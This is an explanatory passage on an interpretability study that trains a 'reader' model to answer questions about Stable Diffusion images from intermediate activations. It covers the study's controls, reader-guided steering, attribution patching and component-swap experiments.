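In the second row, the reader gets activations from the wrong pictures. These could still help it answer, because they look like its training data and may suggest what Stable Diffusion tends to draw, but they contain no information about the particular picture. With the correct activations, the reader scores 33 points higher on details in the prompt and 29 points higher on the others, so it must be using information about that picture.

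The third row addresses whether the answer was already visible. At any step, the noise that Stable Diffusion predicts implies an estimate of the finished picture,

estimate of z₀ = (zₜ − σₜ · predicted noise) / αₜ

where zₜ is the partly denoised picture and αₜ and σₜ are its shares of image and noise. The team decoded this estimate into pixels and gave it to Llama 3.2 11B Vision, a vision-language model somewhat larger than the reader. Its low score suggests that the activations contain details that are still too blurred to see. But the comparison favours the reader, which had practised on 2.5 million questions of this kind, while Llama 3.2 was an off-the-shelf model. Even without any activations, the reader came within 8 points of it on details that are not in the prompt. A vision-language model trained on the blurred pictures and the same questions would have been a fairer opponent.

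The reader might also recover the prompt from the activations and guess the rest, as readers of language models can recover the input text. To check this, the researchers gave the prompt alone to Llama 3.1 8B, and the prompt with the blurred picture to the vision-language model. Both models answered about 80 to 90 per cent of the questions about the prompt correctly, but the reader did better than either on details that the prompt does not specify.

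This makes it unlikely that the reader merely recovers the prompt, but it could still be guessing from patterns it learned in training. For example, it may have learned which colour Stable Diffusion usually gives a letter A, which the two comparison models had no chance to learn. The researchers generated only one picture per prompt. They could test for guessing more directly by generating several pictures from the same prompt with different noise and asking about details that differ between them.

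The evidence that the reader isn't just guessing from the prompt is stronger later in denoising. From step 6 to step 21, accuracy stayed about the same on details in the prompt but tended to rise on other details. If the reader relied only on the prompt, both should have stayed flat. After step 6, accuracy improved little on questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint, but a lot on those about colours, textures and clothing. This order fits the experiments with sparse autoencoder features, in which only early interventions could change the layout. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a low score at step 6 means that the detail is still undecided or that the reader can't find it.

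According to Yamamoto and colleagues, Dahary and colleagues independently found that the positions holding the prompt's words contain a good deal of information about the final picture at early steps. Their reader covered only pictures of a single person.

All these accuracies depend on AI judges. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the questions and reference answers and also judged the main experiment's answers, so it might have favoured wording like its own. To check for this, the team repeated the step 6 test with Gemini as the judge, and the two judges agreed on more than 90 per cent of the reader's answers. But both used GPT-5.6 Luna's references, so their agreement doesn't show that the references describe the pictures correctly. No human checked the judgements. The team also trained readers for only one diffusion model and one random seed, so it is unknown how much the results would vary with other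 models or seeds.

### An inference or a report

Training rewards the reader for predicting the finished picture, regardless of what the diffusion model is computing at the time. If the activations at step 6 represent a beach and the reader answers that the sky is blue, it may have found the colour in the activations or inferred it from the beach. The answer counts as correct in both cases, as long as the sky in the finished picture is blue.

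A prediction based entirely on the activations may still not describe what the model is doing. If the remaining steps add no fresh noise, the partly denoised picture and the prompt determine the final picture, so a powerful enough reader could work out what the later steps will do, including details that play no part in the model's computation at step 6. High accuracy shows that information is available to the reader, but testing whether the diffusion model uses it requires changing the activations and seeing how the picture changes.

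### Steering by the reader's answers

The reader can itself be a guide for such changes. Every operation from the diffusion model's activations to the reader's answer is differentiable, so one can calculate how to alter the diffusion model to make a given answer more likely. Yamamoto's team did this for eight properties, including a pencil-sketch style and rain. For each property, they wrote three questions with a desired answer a⁺ and an undesired answer a⁻, for example "Pencil." and "Photography." as answers to what medium the image is made in. They then trained a small set of extra weights in the diffusion model to minimise

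log(1 + exp(ℓ(a⁻) − ℓ(a⁺)))

averaged over the questions, where ℓ is the average log-probability that the reader gives to the tokens of an answer. If ℓ is −0.5 for "Photography." and −2 for "Pencil.", the loss is 1.70. If the values are the other way round, it is 0.20. A second term kept the reader's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to what they had been.

This is a demanding test, because optimisation often finds ways to fool a network. The altered activations could have made the reader answer "Pencil." while the picture remained a photograph. The team generated pictures from 32 new prompts per property, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether each picture had the property. They compared methods at equal limits on how much the picture changed, as measured by DreamSim, a learned measure of visual difference:

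| Method | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.4 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model in place of the reader | 16.4% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| Concept Sliders | 16.8% | 56.6% | 75.8% |
| Reader | 40.6% | 67.6% | 81.2% |

Concept Sliders, an earlier method, trains extra weights from pairs of phrases, such as "as a pencil sketch" and "as a photograph". The vision-language model in the first row received the decoded estimate from step 6 and gave a wrong answer in one case. When asked for a minimal composition with a plain background, the steered model replaced the scene with a close-up of a glowing display.

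The reader's lead over Concept Sliders is largest at the tightest limit, but part of it may come from the choice of strengths. The researchers tried only four strengths for Concept Sliders and six for the reader, and used the unaltered model if no strength within the limit helped. For this reason, Concept Sliders scored 0 per cent on pencil sketches at the tightest limit, compared with 50 per cent at the next. A strength between those tried might have scored above 0 at the tightest limit. For every method, the researchers also chose the best strength using the same 32 prompts on which they report results.

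The steering results support the claim that the reader responds to activations that influence the picture. They provide little evidence about individual units, because the extra weights altered the attention layers in 21 blocks at once.

### Estimating what each component contributes

The team scored 1,375 components in the first 21 blocks of the diffusion model to find which ones matter for a property. Most are attention heads, and the rest are whole layers of neurons and the constant terms that attention layers add. Where a head reads from both image positions and words, they scored the two contributions separately.

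To score a component directly, one generates two pictures from the same noise with prompts that differ only in the property, such as "red door" and "blue door", then copies the component's output from one run into the other and measures how much the result changes. Doing this for every component takes 1,375 extra runs per pair of prompts. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, avoids these runs by estimating the changes from gradients.

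The quantity to explain is the reader's preference for one answer over the other,

M = ℓ(red) − ℓ(blue)

given the activations at step 6. Let w(red) and w(blue) be a component's outputs in the two runs. The basic estimate multiplies the difference between them by the gradient of M, which gives the change in M for a small change in each coordinate of the output:

score = (w(red) − w(blue)) · ∂M/∂w

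If the output differs by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so copying this component's output from the red run into the blue run should raise the preference for "red" by about 0.5.

The gap between two runs can be large, however. The team therefore moved the model's input from the blue run to the red run in small stages and used a weighted average of the gradients at 32 points on the way:

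score = (w(red) − w(blue)) · Σᵢ βᵢ (∂M/∂w)ᵢ

where βᵢ is the weight of point i. Suppose an output has a single coordinate that differs by 2, and its gradient at four equally weighted points is 0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Using only the first point would give a score of 0, but the average gradient is 0.5, which gives a score of 1.

The gradient from the reader's answer has a short path because the reader takes the activations at step 6 as input. A gradient from a vision-language model's answer about the finished picture would have to pass back through more than 20 denoising steps, which can make it unstable.

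### Swapping the highest-scoring components

The scores estimate changes in the reader's answer, so the team also tested whether the components affect the picture. They ran the image generator on the first prompt of a pair and, at all 28 steps, replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring components with those from the second prompt's run. A swap succeeded if the picture showed the second prompt's value of the property. Pictures in which nothing was recognisable counted as failures. The test used 16 new prompt pairs for each of five properties: style, colour saturation, main subject, wetness and the colour of a door.

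| Components swapped | Random | Chosen with the vision-language model | Chosen with the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5% | 32.5% | 56.2% |
| 8 | 8.7% | 38.8% | 65.0% |
| 16 | 8.7% | 58.8% | 81.2% |
| 32 | 12.5% | 60.0% | 86.3% |

Swapping four components, 0.3 per cent of the total, changed the property in more than half of the pairs. This is good evidence that the property depends on these components as a group, because all later layers and steps could respond to the swap, and the change was in the picture rather than in the reader's answer. The random components were of the same kinds as the chosen ones, so the difference between their effects doesn't come from comparing heads with whole layers of neurons.

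The reader's advantage over the vision-language model varied with the property. For style, the reader's components succeeded in at least 50 per cent of pairs, compared with at most 19 per cent for the vision-language model's. For door colour, the two did equally well once the team swapped 16 or more components.

The swaps don't show that a component is specific to one property. The neuron layer in the first block scored highly for all five properties, probably because everything the model computes builds on it. Swapping a component that carries much of the difference between two runs will transfer the style along with whatever else differs.

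Another experiment tested specificity. The team steered the model again, but attached the extra weights to only eight components. These were the top eight for the property itself, the top eight for the main subject, or eight at random. In each case they judged 200 pictures:

| Intended change | Random components | Main-subject components | Components for the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door to blue | 9.5% | 24.5% | 33.0% |
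| Dry to wet | 4.0% | 6.5% | 12.0% |
| Vivid colours to greyscale | 0.0% | 9.0% | 33.0% |
| Photograph to oil painting | 19.0% | 27.5% | 59.5% |

The matching components worked best in all four cases, so the scores contain information about particular properties. The difference was large for greyscale and oil painting. For door colour, the main-subject components succeeded about three quarters as often as the matching ones, which suggests that the eight components are only partly specific to colour.

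### From a property to its components

Attribution patching ranks components by their relevance to a chosen property, whereas a label describes the role of a given component. The head relevance vectors for Stable Diffusion also start from named concepts, but they require example words chosen in advance. The reader model works with any property that can be expressed in a question and two prompts.

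Ranking first for a property isn't enough to label a head. The top head for wetness may matter just as much for fog or glass, which only testing for those would reveal. With only five properties tested, "wetness" would be a guess at the head's role, chosen as the best of five options. The neuron layers are also much larger than the units in other studies, so a layer's high score doesn't show which of its neurons are responsible.

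A component's rank also depends on the denoising step. When Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the analysis with the readers for steps 13 and 21, heads that attend to the prompt's words accounted for a shrinking share of the positive scores, and the four highest-scoring components accounted for a growing share. They suggest that the model relies less on the prompt once the picture has taken shape.
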